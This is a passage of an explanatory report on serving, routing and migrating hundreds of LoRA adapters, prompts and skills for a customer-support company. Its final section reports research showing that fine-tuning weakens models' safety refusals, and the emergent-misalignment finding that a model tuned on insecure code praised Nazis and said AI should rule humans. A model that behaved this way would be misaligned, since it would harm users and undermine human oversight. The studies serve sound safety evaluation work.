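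Published speedups are hard to compare because the baselines differ. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 serving systems and found that 27 papers used "vLLM" as a baseline, but in at least five different configurations. Only 17 of those papers used its built-in support for multiple adapters. Others used merged copies or a base model with no adapters. Reported gains range from a few percent to 57.9 times, and the largest was measured against merged copies of a 70-billion-parameter model. The median system was tested mainly with 20 adapters, so there is much less evidence about 500 adapters than the number of papers suggests.

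### Whether adapters scale poorly

Yang and colleagues predicted that customizing weights would scale poorly as the number of tasks grows. They are right about merged copies, because five hundred of them would fill the memory of a hundred H100s and leave no room to process requests.

The prediction does not hold for serving separate adapters. Adapters take up less GPU memory than cached 2,000-token prompts, and serving slows down by roughly a factor of two when a batch contains more than a hundred adapters. Better software can remove much of that slowdown.

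Building the adapters is a larger problem. At the earlier estimate of about $500 each, 50 adapters cost $25,000 and 500 cost $250,000. Of that $250,000, about $165,000 goes to labels, $80,000 to engineers' time, and only about $6,000 to training, even at Together AI's minimum charges. The company could automate much of the engineers' work by using the same training program for every task, and it could avoid the extra labels by distilling its existing prompts. Neither saving would help much with tasks that receive almost no requests.

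Traffic is probably very uneven across tasks. One operator in Kliukovkin's review had deployed more than a thousand adapters for one model in one region, and the five most popular received over 70% of the requests. He found no public record of language-model requests that identifies the adapter used, so this is only one operator's experience. Suppose the company's 500 tasks receive a million requests a month, with 70% going to the busiest five. Each of those five would average 140,000 requests a month, and each of the other 495 about 600. At $0.75 per million prompt tokens, an adapter for one of the busy tasks would recover its $500 in under three months, while an adapter for an average quiet task would take 46 years.

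This supports Yang and colleagues' advice to reserve weight training for a small number of valuable, stable tasks, but for a different reason. Although the server can handle hundreds of adapters, most tasks are too small to justify the work of making one, unless the adapter is needed for accuracy.

Some of the work grows with the number of tasks whichever approach the company chooses. The 200,000 test labels for 500 tasks would cost about $67,000 at the wage used earlier. Each task also needs an owner who keeps the specification up to date, reviews changes and investigates complaints. If that takes an hour a month per task, 500 tasks require about three full-time employees.

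The company can reduce all these costs by defining fewer tasks. If ten shops use the same six refund categories but have different return periods, one prompt or adapter can sort messages for all of them, with the relevant shop's policy supplied as text. The test set should still contain messages from each shop, but staff would maintain one set of label definitions instead of ten.

### Avoiding a training run for every task

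The company could train one adapter on several tasks, with a short instruction in each example to identify the task. Capacity is unlikely to be a problem for tasks like refund sorting, because the training labels for 500 such tasks would fill less than 2% of a rank-16 adapter's estimated capacity. But changing one task means retraining the shared adapter and retesting all the others, so it makes sense to combine tasks that change together, such as sorting refunds, exchanges and returns.

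If the company already has separate adapters, it can merge them without more training. For two tasks, the merged matrix is

W + c₁B₁A₁ + c₂B₂A₂

where c₁ and c₂ set the strength of each adapter. A refund message now receives the correction from the refund adapter and also the one from the other task. If the second adapter barely responds to refund messages, it does little harm. If the adapters respond to the same features but push the output in different directions, they interfere with each other. With 50 adapters, each message receives 49 unwanted corrections. Averaging them makes the unwanted corrections smaller, but it also reduces the useful one to 2% of its trained strength.

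Averaging the A and B matrices separately creates another problem. For two adapters, the result is

¼(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms combine half of one adapter with half of the other, although nobody trained those halves to work together. Adding the full products avoids these terms, but the sum of 50 rank-16 products can have rank 800, so the merged adapter may be far larger than any of the originals.

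Park and colleagues describe several ways to reduce interference, some of which choose a different strength for each task, layer or parameter. LoRA-LEGO splits each adapter into its rank-1 parts, clusters similar parts from different tasks, and builds a new adapter from the cluster averages. *Compress then Serve* compromises between merging adapters and keeping them separate. Each task keeps some of its own behavior through its own Σᵢ. If every task had the same Σᵢ, the result would be a single merged adapter.

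A library of adapters avoids interference by keeping the adapters separate and using a router to choose among them. The router is usually a set of learned weights or a small neural network. Some routers choose once for a whole task, and others choose for each input. Routers can also mix adapters. A new task such as handling exchange requests might combine the adapters for refunds and deliveries, and only the mixing weights would need training.

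Most serving software is not designed to choose an adapter for each request. Almost all of the 62 systems in Kliukovkin's review are built for requests that already name their adapter, and only three choose the adapter as part of serving. One of the three, MoLoRA, can choose a different adapter for each token. Studies of routing usually measure answer quality but not how much choosing an adapter slows down the server, so the company would have to measure that itself.

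Another approach is to train a network that generates adapters. Text-to-LoRA, for example, takes a written description of a task and outputs the numbers for A and B. Training the network takes a lot of compute, but each new task then needs only a description and one run of the network. Researchers have also generated adapters from documents, which might let a company turn a returns policy into an adapter.

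A generated adapter can save the 2,000 prompt tokens on each request. But unlike an adapter trained on labeled messages, it cannot learn a labeling convention that the task description leaves out. Generated adapters therefore seem most useful for tasks that are easy to describe and have too little traffic to justify collecting labels. They still need a test set, because staff cannot tell what an adapter will do by reading its weights.

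### Sending each request to the right task

For many tasks, the company's software can choose the right customization without involving a model. For example, when a shopper fills in the refund form, the server can attach the refund prompt or adapter. A general chat window needs a router, because the shopper might ask about anything.

Routing errors reduce the accuracy of both approaches. Suppose the refund prompt is right 96% of the time and the adapter 98%, as in the invented test, but the router correctly routes only 95% of refund messages. If the two kinds of error are independent, overall accuracy falls to about 91% with the prompt and 93% with the adapter. Improving the router could help more than replacing the prompt with the adapter.

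The most direct method is to ask a language model about each task separately, but every added task then requires another model call. *Signals and Queries* (Marcovitz, 2026) measured this for Parlant, a framework for customer-service agents. An airline agent had 36 policies, such as rules on cancellations and pets. Checking which of them applied to a customer's latest message took 36 model calls and about 69,000 tokens. At the same rate, 500 policies would take almost a million tokens per message.

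Marcovitz replaced these calls with one small classifier per policy. A language model first writes ten messages that should trigger the policy and ten similar ones that should not. For cancellations, "I need to cancel my flight" is a positive example, while a request to move a flight to Thursday is a negative one. An embedding model, which turns text into a vector that reflects its meaning, converts the examples into vectors. Logistic regression then finds a weight vector w and a constant b that separate the two groups. For a new message with vector q, the score is

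w · q + b

and the policy applies if the score exceeds a threshold. The server computes q once for each message and uses it for every policy. Scoring all 36 took 37 microseconds after that.

The classifiers work only as a first filter. With Gemini's embedding model, they found 93% of the policies that a language-model judge labeled relevant (recall), but only 32% of the policies they selected were relevant (precision). Comparing the message with each policy's text also found 93%, with a precision of 31%. The classifiers had a clearer advantage after Marcovitz replaced the invented examples with messages from other conversations, which raised precision from 34% to 44% while keeping recall at 90% or more. Nearly all of that gain came from better negative examples. The judge was the component that Parlant's engine uses, and Marcovitz did not check its decisions against people's.

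Marcovitz also compared the small classifiers with SetFit, a method that fine-tunes a separate copy of a small embedding model for each policy. Updating a classifier took about 7 milliseconds, while updating a SetFit model took about 5 seconds. Each classifier took up 12 KB and each SetFit model about 90 MB, so 500 policies would need 6 MB with classifiers or 45 GB with SetFit. SetFit also had to process each message once per policy, because the policies didn't share a model. Despite the extra computation, SetFit was slightly less accurate than logistic regression on embeddings from the same model without fine-tuning.

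These figures seem to favor keeping tasks out of the weights, but they concern encoders, not models that write replies, and the small classifiers are also trained weights. The comparison therefore shows the advantage of adding small parts to a shared model over making a full copy for each task. Separate LoRA adapters have the same advantage over adapters merged into the model. Adapters on a shared embedding model would have come closer to matching the classifiers, although each adapter would still need its own pass over every message.

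### Choosing among hundreds of skills

An agent with a library of skills often does its own routing, using the skills' names and descriptions to decide which files to open as it works. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, tested this approach with growing libraries. They gave three open models 82 tasks from SkillsBench and a library containing the skills each task needed plus up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. In a second version, a separate model call chose up to five skills before the agent started. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

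| Irrelevant skills added | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed skills opened, agent chooses while working | 73.6% | 53.3% | 27.4% |
| Tasks solved, agent chooses while working | 51.6% | 49.4% | 38.6% |
| Tasks solved, skills chosen beforehand | 54.9% | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| Tokens per run, agent chooses while working | 498,000 | 632,000 | 1,966,000 |
| Tokens per run, skills chosen beforehand | 494,000 | 508,000 | 547,000 |

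The agents rarely opened the wrong skill, but as irrelevant skills were added, they more often opened none, from 9% of runs with no irrelevant skills to 52% with 1,000. When the same models only had to pick skills from the full list, they identified 74% of the needed ones. They could evidently recognize the right skills but often failed to look for them while working on a task.

The details of irrelevant skills caused more trouble than the length of the list. On a subset of ten tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced those details with placeholders of about the same length, and the share of needed skills that the agents opened rose from 19% to 64%. Telling the agents to consider skills first raised the share only to 45%.

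Choosing skills beforehand solves much of this problem, but with 1,000 irrelevant skills it added a median delay of 19 seconds. That hardly matters in 17-minute runs, but a shopper waiting in a chat window would notice it. A fixed choice can also leave out a skill the agent later needs.

Researchers disagree about when a skill library becomes too large. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the drop in performance came between one skill and ten, with little change up to 30. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) tested libraries of 5 to 200 skills and found that accuracy stayed stable up to a certain size and then fell sharply. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested only how well models choose skills. Performance began to fall clearly at about 26 irrelevant skills for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 55 for GPT-5.5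 and 194 for Opus 4.7. DeepSeek missed the right skills almost every time at about 6,400 irrelevant skills, and the other two did not reach that point even at 50,000.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how similar the skills were. GPT-5.5's selection score (F1) was 0.84 with 50 skills unrelated to the task, but 0.59 with 50 wrong skills that closely resembled the right one. The company's 500 tasks all concern customer support, so it should expect selection to worsen sooner than it would with 500 unrelated tasks. Li found that choosing in stages helps. A router could first classify a message as concerning payments, deliveries or returns, then choose among the skills in that group.

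Better descriptions also help a model select the right skills. *Skill++* (2026) describes a program that rewrites the name and description of each new skill before adding it to the library. The program finds the most similar existing skill, explains how the new one differs, and lists related tasks that the new skill does not cover. The test library grew from 27 skills to 731, and most requests needed several skills. A model selected every needed skill for 36.4% of requests with the original descriptions and 76.3% with the rewritten ones.

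Search can narrow down much larger libraries. *Toollery* (2026) reports results for about 79,000 skills and tools, whose full descriptions would take 43 million tokens. Searching the original descriptions ranked a correct item first for 55% of requests, compared with 92% for Toollery's expanded descriptions. Each search took about 0.6 seconds. The server can then show the agent only the top ten results, which take about 28,000 tokens.

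Adding a skill can break routing that used to work, even if nobody changes the existing skills or the model. In the *Skill++* experiment with original descriptions, 115 requests went to the right skills when those skills first became available, but 62 of them failed by the time the library was complete. The company should keep a routing test with perhaps ten messages per task and run the full test whenever it adds a task. For 500 tasks, that is 5,000 short requests. Some of the messages should be close to the boundary between similar tasks, such as refunding a late parcel and tracking one.

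## Keeping customizations working when the base model changes

Adding a task can break the routing of a few others, but replacing the base model affects every task at once. The support company replaces its base model twice a year, and each time it has to find out which prompts and adapters still work and repair the rest.

### Why an adapter belongs to one base model

Up to a scaling constant, an adapter adds BAh to a layer's output. Training fits the matrices A and B to the activations h of one particular base model.

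Suppose an update changes the earlier layers, so that the same message now produces the activation h + e. The adapter then adds

BA(h + e) = BAh + BAe

Nobody trained the adapter to add BAe. Even BAh may now be wrong, because the layer's weights have changed and that correction may no longer suit them. For example, suppose one row of A detects double charges by measuring the activation along one direction. If the update rotates that direction by 60 degrees, the row responds half as strongly, since cos 60° = 0.5. The server loads the adapter without warning because its matrices still have the right shape.

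If the new model has a different design, the old adapter may not load at all. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers with ordinary attention. Its successor, Qwen3.5-2B, has 24 layers, and 18 of them use linear attention, which takes less compute and has different matrices, so many of the old adapter's matrices have nothing to attach to. The vocabulary also grew from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000.

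### Starting from the old adapter

PortLLM, a method proposed in 2024, attaches the old adapter to the new base model without further training. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, training an adapter on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and then continuing to train the base model on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news in turn. After every stage, the old adapter did worse than it had on the original model, but better than the updated model did without an adapter. It did best after the final stage, when the base model had received the most extra training, so the kind of update evidently matters as well as the amount.

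ReLoRA uses the old adapter as a starting point for new training. It begins with

α × (change in the base model) + β × (old adapter)

where the change is the difference between the new and old base weights, compressed to the adapter's rank. A search program tries 20 pairs of α and β on 512 validation examples and keeps the pair with the lowest loss. Training then proceeds as usual, except for a penalty on moving away from the starting point. The penalty is strong at first and a tenth as strong later.

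The search always chose a β between 1.4 and 1.9, so the old adapter worked best at more than its trained strength. This could be because the adapter responds more weakly to the changed activations, as in the 60-degree example, but the ReLoRA experiments don't test that. The values of α, from 0.1 to 0.7, are harder to explain, because the new base model already contains the whole update and a positive α applies part of it twice.

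The table shows the results on six tasks after Xu and colleagues updated Llama 3.1 8B with OpenOrca, a public instruction dataset.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| New adapter from scratch | 88.8 | 12,628 |
| Old adapter, then further training | 89.2 | 6,671 |
| ReLoRA | 89.9 | 5,437 |

Continuing to train the old adapter nearly halved the training time, and ReLoRA's additional steps saved another 18%. The abstract reports a speedup of up to 8.9 times, but that figure measures only the time to reach a target accuracy on a single task. It also conflicts with other figures in the paper, which give 71 hours for training from scratch to reach the target but only 47 hours for the complete run. The overall speedup of 2.3 times is a safer guide.

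Real updates may be harder to handle. Xu and colleagues made all the updates in this comparison by training a rank-64 LoRA adapter, so the changes to the base model were low-rank. A new commercial or open release can change the weights much more.

### Training the new model on the old one's answers

Chen and colleagues' system, also called Heirloom, is for phones that have a personal adapter trained on a user's habits but have since deleted the user's labels. Their main test used tags that 19 people had given to films. The model had to predict which of 15 tags a person would choose for a film, based on the film's description.

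Copying the adapter worked badly even when the base model's design stayed the same. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 replaced Qwen3-4B, accuracy with the copied adapter fell 7.2 points from 58.9%, and it fell for 18 of the 19 users. The update also turned 23% of the previously correct answers into wrong ones, a change researchers call a negative flip. Those flips amount to about 13 points of accuracy, so newly correct answers must have offset nearly half of that loss.

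Heirloom carries over the old model's behavior instead of its weights:

1. It runs the old model, with its adapter, on stored inputs and saves the probability of each tag.
2. It unloads the old model, because a phone may not have room for both, and loads the new one.
3. It trains a new adapter to give the same probabilities.

For an input x, the loss is

Σ p_old(tag | x) log [p_old(tag | x) / p_new(tag | x)]

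summed over the 15 tags. This resembles context distillation, with the old model as the teacher. Because the sum covers tags and not the whole vocabulary, the two models can split text into tokens differently.

The table gives accuracy on films kept out of training, with the negative flip rate in brackets. The "vendor's adapter" is trained on other people's films, without any data from the user.

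| Update | Before | Vendor's adapter | Retrained on labels | Heirloom, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | 54.3 | 38.9 (47) | 56.7 (21) | 56.2 (14) |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | 58.9 | 46.7 (38) | 61.2 (15) | 59.5 (15) |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 57.0 | 43.3 (38) | 57.2 (17) | 56.7 (13) |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 58.9 | 44.5 (37) | 58.3 (17) | 58.1 (13) |

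Heirloom came within 1.7 points of retraining each time, without any labels, and usually caused fewer negative flips. This stability also means that it copies the old model's mistakes, while retraining corrects more of them. Training on only the old model's top tag, instead of its probabilities, lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points, presumably because it discards information about which other tags were almost as likely.

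For comparison, Chen and colleagues implemented LoRASuite, a published method for converting an adapter's weights, and applied it to the Phi update. The new model scored 8.9% with the converted adapter and 26.3% with no adapter. They had to write the code from the paper's equations, so a better implementation might score higher.

Written answers were harder to carry over. In headline writing, retraining on the user's own headlines scored 0.80 and 0.99 points higher than Heirloom on a measure of word overlap, where scores were only about 12 to 15. A single generated headline contains less information than probabilities for 15 tags, and Heirloom also used fewer articles.

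The two papers differ on whether the old adapter is a useful starting point. In Chen and colleagues' Qwen3-4B refresh, starting from a copy of it instead of the vendor's adapter lowered accuracy by 1.0 point for retraining and 5.1 points for Heirloom. But the vendor's adapter could already do the task, while ReLoRA compared the old adapter with an untrained one. The ReLoRA updates were probably milder too. The support company could try both starting points on a few tasks before deciding which to use for the rest.

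The company keeps its labeled messages, so it should normally retrain on those. Distillation is more useful when a shop has required the company to delete the labels but not the messages, or when consistent behavior matters more than correcting old errors.

### The yearly cost of retraining

Xu and colleagues estimate that retraining 2,000 adapters after an update would take 8,000 GPU-hours. They assume four hours per adapter on an A100, an older data-center GPU, but did not measure this. At that rate, with two updates a year, the support company would need 400 GPU-hours a year for 50 tasks and 4,000 for 500. Retraining after each update would keep an eight-GPU server busy for about a day with 50 tasks and more than ten days with 500.

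The three training runs for a task like refund sorting should take several minutes in total on one GPU, far less than four hours. At ten minutes a task, 500 tasks need about 170 GPU-hours a year.

Engineers' time is likely to cost more. At the earlier estimate of $170 to retrain an adapter with existing labels, the yearly bill would be $17,000 for 50 tasks and $170,000 for 500, nearly all of it wages. But because the data and specification haven't changed, a program can repeat the old training settings on the new base model, score the result and alert an engineer only if it fails. If that reduced the average to $30 per retraining, 500 tasks would cost $30,000 a year.

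### Prompts written for another model

A text prompt needs no conversion, since any language model takes text as input. Sometimes it also works well on a different model, as the prompts GEPA optimized for Qwen did on GPT-4.1 Mini. But people usually develop a prompt by correcting one model's errors, so it may include instructions that a newer model follows too literally and leave out rules that the old model followed by default.

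In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe how this affected their company, Tursio, whose software turns business questions into database queries. Tursio developed its prompts on GPT-4-32k, where they passed every test. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the tests and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%. GPT-4.1 failed to sort results by date when someone asked about a trend "over time", because it inferred fewer unstated steps. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks that the software could not parse.

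One of the old prompts for extracting filters from a question had only brief rules about column names, followed by examples. The new version specifies the output format and what to return when there are no filters, and includes an instruction to infer columns that the question implies. GPT-4.1 passed every test with the rewritten prompts.

The original score of 100% probably exaggerates the damage, because staff had refined the prompts on GPT-4-32k using these tests, so another model was likely to do somewhat worse. The perfect score after the rewrite is inflated for the same reason. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that regression tests protect only the current workload, and they built another set of 110 questions from production queries for later migrations.

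Apple gives developers similar advice about its on-device language model. *Foundation Models updates* told them to retest their prompts when the model changed in version 26.4 of Apple's operating systems and again in version 27, and to keep separate prompts for each model version if necessary. *Updating prompts for new model versions* recommends running the same prompts on the old and new models and looking for unexpected differences. A developer reported in the Apple developer forum thread *Foundation Models* that the iOS 27 beta refused a health app's prompts. One report about a beta version is weak evidence, but it shows the kind of failure developers should test for.

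Whether an update helps or harms can depend on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept two prompts fixed while changing the model that graded, from 0 to 3, how relevant a passage is to a search query. With one prompt, UMBRELA, the model gives the grade directly. With the other, EXAM, the model rates how well the passage answers a list of questions, and a program converts the ratings into a grade. The table shows how often the grade exactly matched a person's on the 2019 test collection.

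| Update | UMBRELA (%) | EXAM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8 → 35.6 | 39.0 → 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1 → 42.8 | 47.9 → 15.2 |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B | 42.8 → 36.1 | 15.2 → 56.4 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0 → 35.9 | 14.1 → 31.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 52.3 |

The same GPT update lowered accuracy by 20 points with one prompt and raised it by 6 with the other. A general benchmark score for GPT-5 Mini could not have predicted both results.

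Yu and colleagues also counted negative flips across two test collections. With UMBRELA, the rate for the GPT update was 28.0%. This fits the other figures as a share of all grades, which means that GPT-5 Mini got nearly half of the previously correct grades wrong. They describe it as a share of the older model's correct grades, but accuracy fell too far for that to be possible. The rate was 6.7% even for the move to Llama 3.1, which greatly improved accuracy, and only 2.3% for the small step from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

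If the company's tests use a language model to grade written replies, the company should keep the grader's version fixed while it updates the base model. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether the replies changed or only the grading did.

### Changes that an average hides

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how individual answers changed between GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model the same 900 questions, 50 times each, changing only the model's name in the request. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. When they shuffled the answers between versions to simulate an update with no effect, they found no reliable changes.

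| Update and benchmark | Change in average (points) | Reliably better (%) | Reliably worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5, SuperGPQA (knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| 5.4 to 5.5, Omni-MATH hard (mathematics) | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| 5.4 to 5.5, IFBench (precise instructions) | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
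| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

In every row, performance improved on some questions and declined on others. A company that looked only at the averages would have accepted GPT-5.5 on all three benchmarks, although the model did reliably worse on 5% to 8% of the questions.

The 3.9-point drop on IFBench came almost entirely from formatting. It shrank to 0.04 points when Xu and Wu used the benchmark's looser scoring, which forgives small format differences. Constrained decoding would prevent most such errors in refund sorting, but they could still cause failures when an agent's output goes straight into other software.

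Running each test once is a poor way to find negative flips when a model's answers vary. Xu and Wu picked one of the 50 answers at random for each question and model. Across all three pairs of versions, 175 answers went from right to wrong, but only 87 of those flips were on questions that the newer version reliably did worse on. The full data contained 202 of these reliable regressions, so the single answers missed more than half of them.

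Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models were neither always right nor always wrong, so an easy, stable task should have fewer changes. Refund sorting is also less random than these tests, because the server can always choose the most probable label.

### Rebuilding vector prompts and steering vectors

Learned vectors are also specific to one version of a model. After an update that keeps the architecture, a prompt of 32 vectors still fits into the input, but the changed layers may respond to it differently. If the new model's embeddings have a different length, the vectors no longer fit. A prefix can fail in more ways because it supplies keys and values for every layer. A steering vector depends on the activations at one layer, which an update changes.

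The ReLoRA and Heirloom experiments transferred only adapters, so they don't show how well vectors would transfer. One could try to convert a vector prompt by fitting a matrix that maps the old model's embeddings of shared tokens to the new model's. But learned vectors usually don't match any real token, so a mapping that works for tokens may still distort them.

Rebuilding is simpler. For a difference-in-means steering vector, the company can repeat the calculation on the new model with its saved replies. For 200 replies of 150 tokens each, the model processes only 30,000 tokens and needs no training. Staff then have to choose the layer and strength again. A vector prompt needs a new training run, much like an adapter. Heirloom's kind of distillation should also work for a vector prompt, because the loss compares only the two models' outputs. In each case, the company needs the original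 examples, or at least the inputs, as well as the vectors.

### When a provider withdraws support

The support company can keep using Llama 3.1 8B for as long as it likes, because it has the weights. Customers who build on a provider's model have less control, and two large providers stopped offering some ways to customize weights in 2026.

Apple let app developers train LoRA adapters for the model built into its operating systems. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each version of the training toolkit matched a specific version of the system model, and developers had to train a separate adapter for each model version they wanted to support. Each adapter took up about 160 MB. Apple warned about the effort of retraining and advised developers to try prompts and tools first.

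The last version of the toolkit, 26.0.0, does not work with version 27 of the operating systems. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, another thread on Apple's forum, a developer asked whether an update was coming and was told "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27". In the thread *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, an Apple support engineer pointed developers to a newer framework, Core AI. Neither reply gives a reason. Apple described its new on-device model in a developer session as "rebuilt from the ground up", which could explain why old adapters no longer work, but not why Apple stopped offering a way to train new ones.

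OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. The table combines dates from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later version of that list.

| Date | What OpenAI scheduled |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | No new training for organizations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| July 2, 2026 | No new training for organizations that had not run a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| November 30, 2026 | Closure of stored prompts and of the evaluation dashboard and API |
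| January 6, 2027 | No new training for the remaining customers |
| January 14, 2027 | Shutdown of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions |

A tuned model stops running when its base model shuts down, so a version of GPT-4.1 that a customer trains on January 5 will last nine days. OpenAI says it regularly retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones, but it gives no reason in the list for ending fine-tuning. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a forum post about the announcement, a customer guesses that OpenAI wants to save money.

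The closure of stored prompts affects customers who did not change the model's weights, but they can recover more easily than customers who tuned a model. OpenAI tells customers with stored prompts to move the text into their own code and recommends another program, Promptfoo, for their evaluations. A customer who tuned GPT-4.1 cannot download the tuned model and can move only the training data, if they kept it.

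### Moving 500 tasks to a new version

For every release of a task, the company should store the exact base version, the prompt, any adapter or vectors, the training data and settings, and the test set, all under one version number. It should also keep the total score and the answer to each test message. The record for an adapter should include a checksum of the base weights (a short code computed from the file), and the server should refuse to load the adapter if the checksum doesn't match. Without this check, an updated base model that looks compatible could cause the same silent failure as in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

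The company should also pin each task to a specific model version, so that the version changes only when someone decides to update it. With a hosted model, this means requesting a dated version where one exists, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, rather than a general name that the provider might redirect to another version. Developers of apps that use Apple's on-device model can't do this, because the model changes when the user updates the operating system. They have to keep prompts ready for both the old and new versions.

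When a new base model arrives, the company tests every existing prompt on it unchanged and retrains every adapter with the same data and settings as before. It then revises any prompts that fail, by hand or with an optimizer such as GEPA. The company can therefore predict how much computing each update will require for the adapters, but not how much editing the prompts will need.

Staff then compare the results item by item. Suppose the old refund adapter got 392 of 400 test messages right and the new one gets 393. The new adapter corrects five of the old one's errors but makes four new ones, three of them on messages that report fraud. It passes the general mark of 95% but fails the stricter mark for fraud, so staff add similar fraud messages to the training data and train it again.

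If each of 500 tasks had four negative flips, reading all 2,000 at 30 seconds each would take about 17 hours per update. For tasks with variable answers, the company should run the whole test set several times on both versions, because rerunning only the flipped items would miss regressions that the first run didn't reveal. Running a 2,000-token prompt on 400 messages ten times would process 8.4 million tokens and cost about $6 at $0.75 per million.

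The server can first run the new version on copies of 1,000 live messages without showing customers its answers. If the old and new versions disagree on 3% of them, staff have only 30 messages to check. This test also covers kinds of messages that the test set lacks.

The new version can then handle perhaps 5% of conversations, with each conversation staying on one version. If refund sorting gets 200,000 requests a month, that is about 330 a day. If the error rate rose from 2% to 4%, there would be about 92 errors a week instead of 46, and staff should notice the increase if they can see most of the errors. If nothing goes wrong, the share can rise in steps.

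The company should keep the old version loaded throughout the release. The second base model takes up another 16 GB, which an H100 can hold. If errors rise, the server sends new conversations to the old base model with its original prompts and adapters, since mixing old and new parts would create an untested combination.

A customer using a hosted model can go back to the old version only until the provider shuts it down. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but says preview models may get as little as two weeks. Tursio moved from GPT-4-32k to GPT-4.5-preview, and OpenAI later gave it three months to leave that model too. A customer should therefore start testing a replacement soon after the notice arrives, while both versions are still running.

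## Checking that a customization has not made the model less safe

A new prompt or adapter can pass every accuracy test and still make the model less safe. Chat models such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are trained to refuse harmful requests. Customization can weaken those refusals, and a test set of 400 refund messages would not reveal the change.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning can make a model less safe by accident. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over ordinary public instruction data, then sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the percentage that received the worst grade.

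| Training data | Llama-2-7b-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3 → 16.1 | 5.5 → 31.8 |
| Dolly | 0.6 → 12.1 | 4.5 → 23.9 |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training the way it forgets other skills, or that training it to always be helpful may make it less likely to refuse. Openly harmful data did far more damage, with a hundred examples raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 91.8%.

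Results for LoRA are more mixed. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and three other models on harmless datasets, then tested the models on 1,840 unsafe questions. Llama Guard 3, a model that detects harmful content, flagged 5.1% of the original Llama's answers. That share was 3.6% for the most accurate adapter trained on science reasoning, 6.5% for school science, 6.9% for school mathematics and 7.8% for yes/no questions. These changes are modest given a margin of error of about 1 point, and the science reasoning adapter improved on the original.

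*RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports that the same model became substantially less safe after LoRA training on the same mathematics dataset. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), LoRA training on harmless data raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. The studies used different tests, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' mathematics adapters looked safer than the original Llama on one set of unsafe questions and less safe on another.

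Adapters with very short outputs are especially easy to misjudge. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model appeared to give harmful answers 49% of the time, but many of its answers were single letters, which Llama Guard often labeled unsafe. The refund adapter would have a similar problem, since it would probably answer a dangerous question with "other". But the server restricts it to six labels, so it cannot write anything harmful. The company needs these tests mainly for adapters that write replies.

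*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that preference training with DPO can weaken safety even when its purpose is to teach refusals. If training makes both replies in a pair less probable, the lost probability can go to replies with the opposite meaning.

### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. When asked open questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or said that AI should rule over humans. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, nor did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested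 for teaching.

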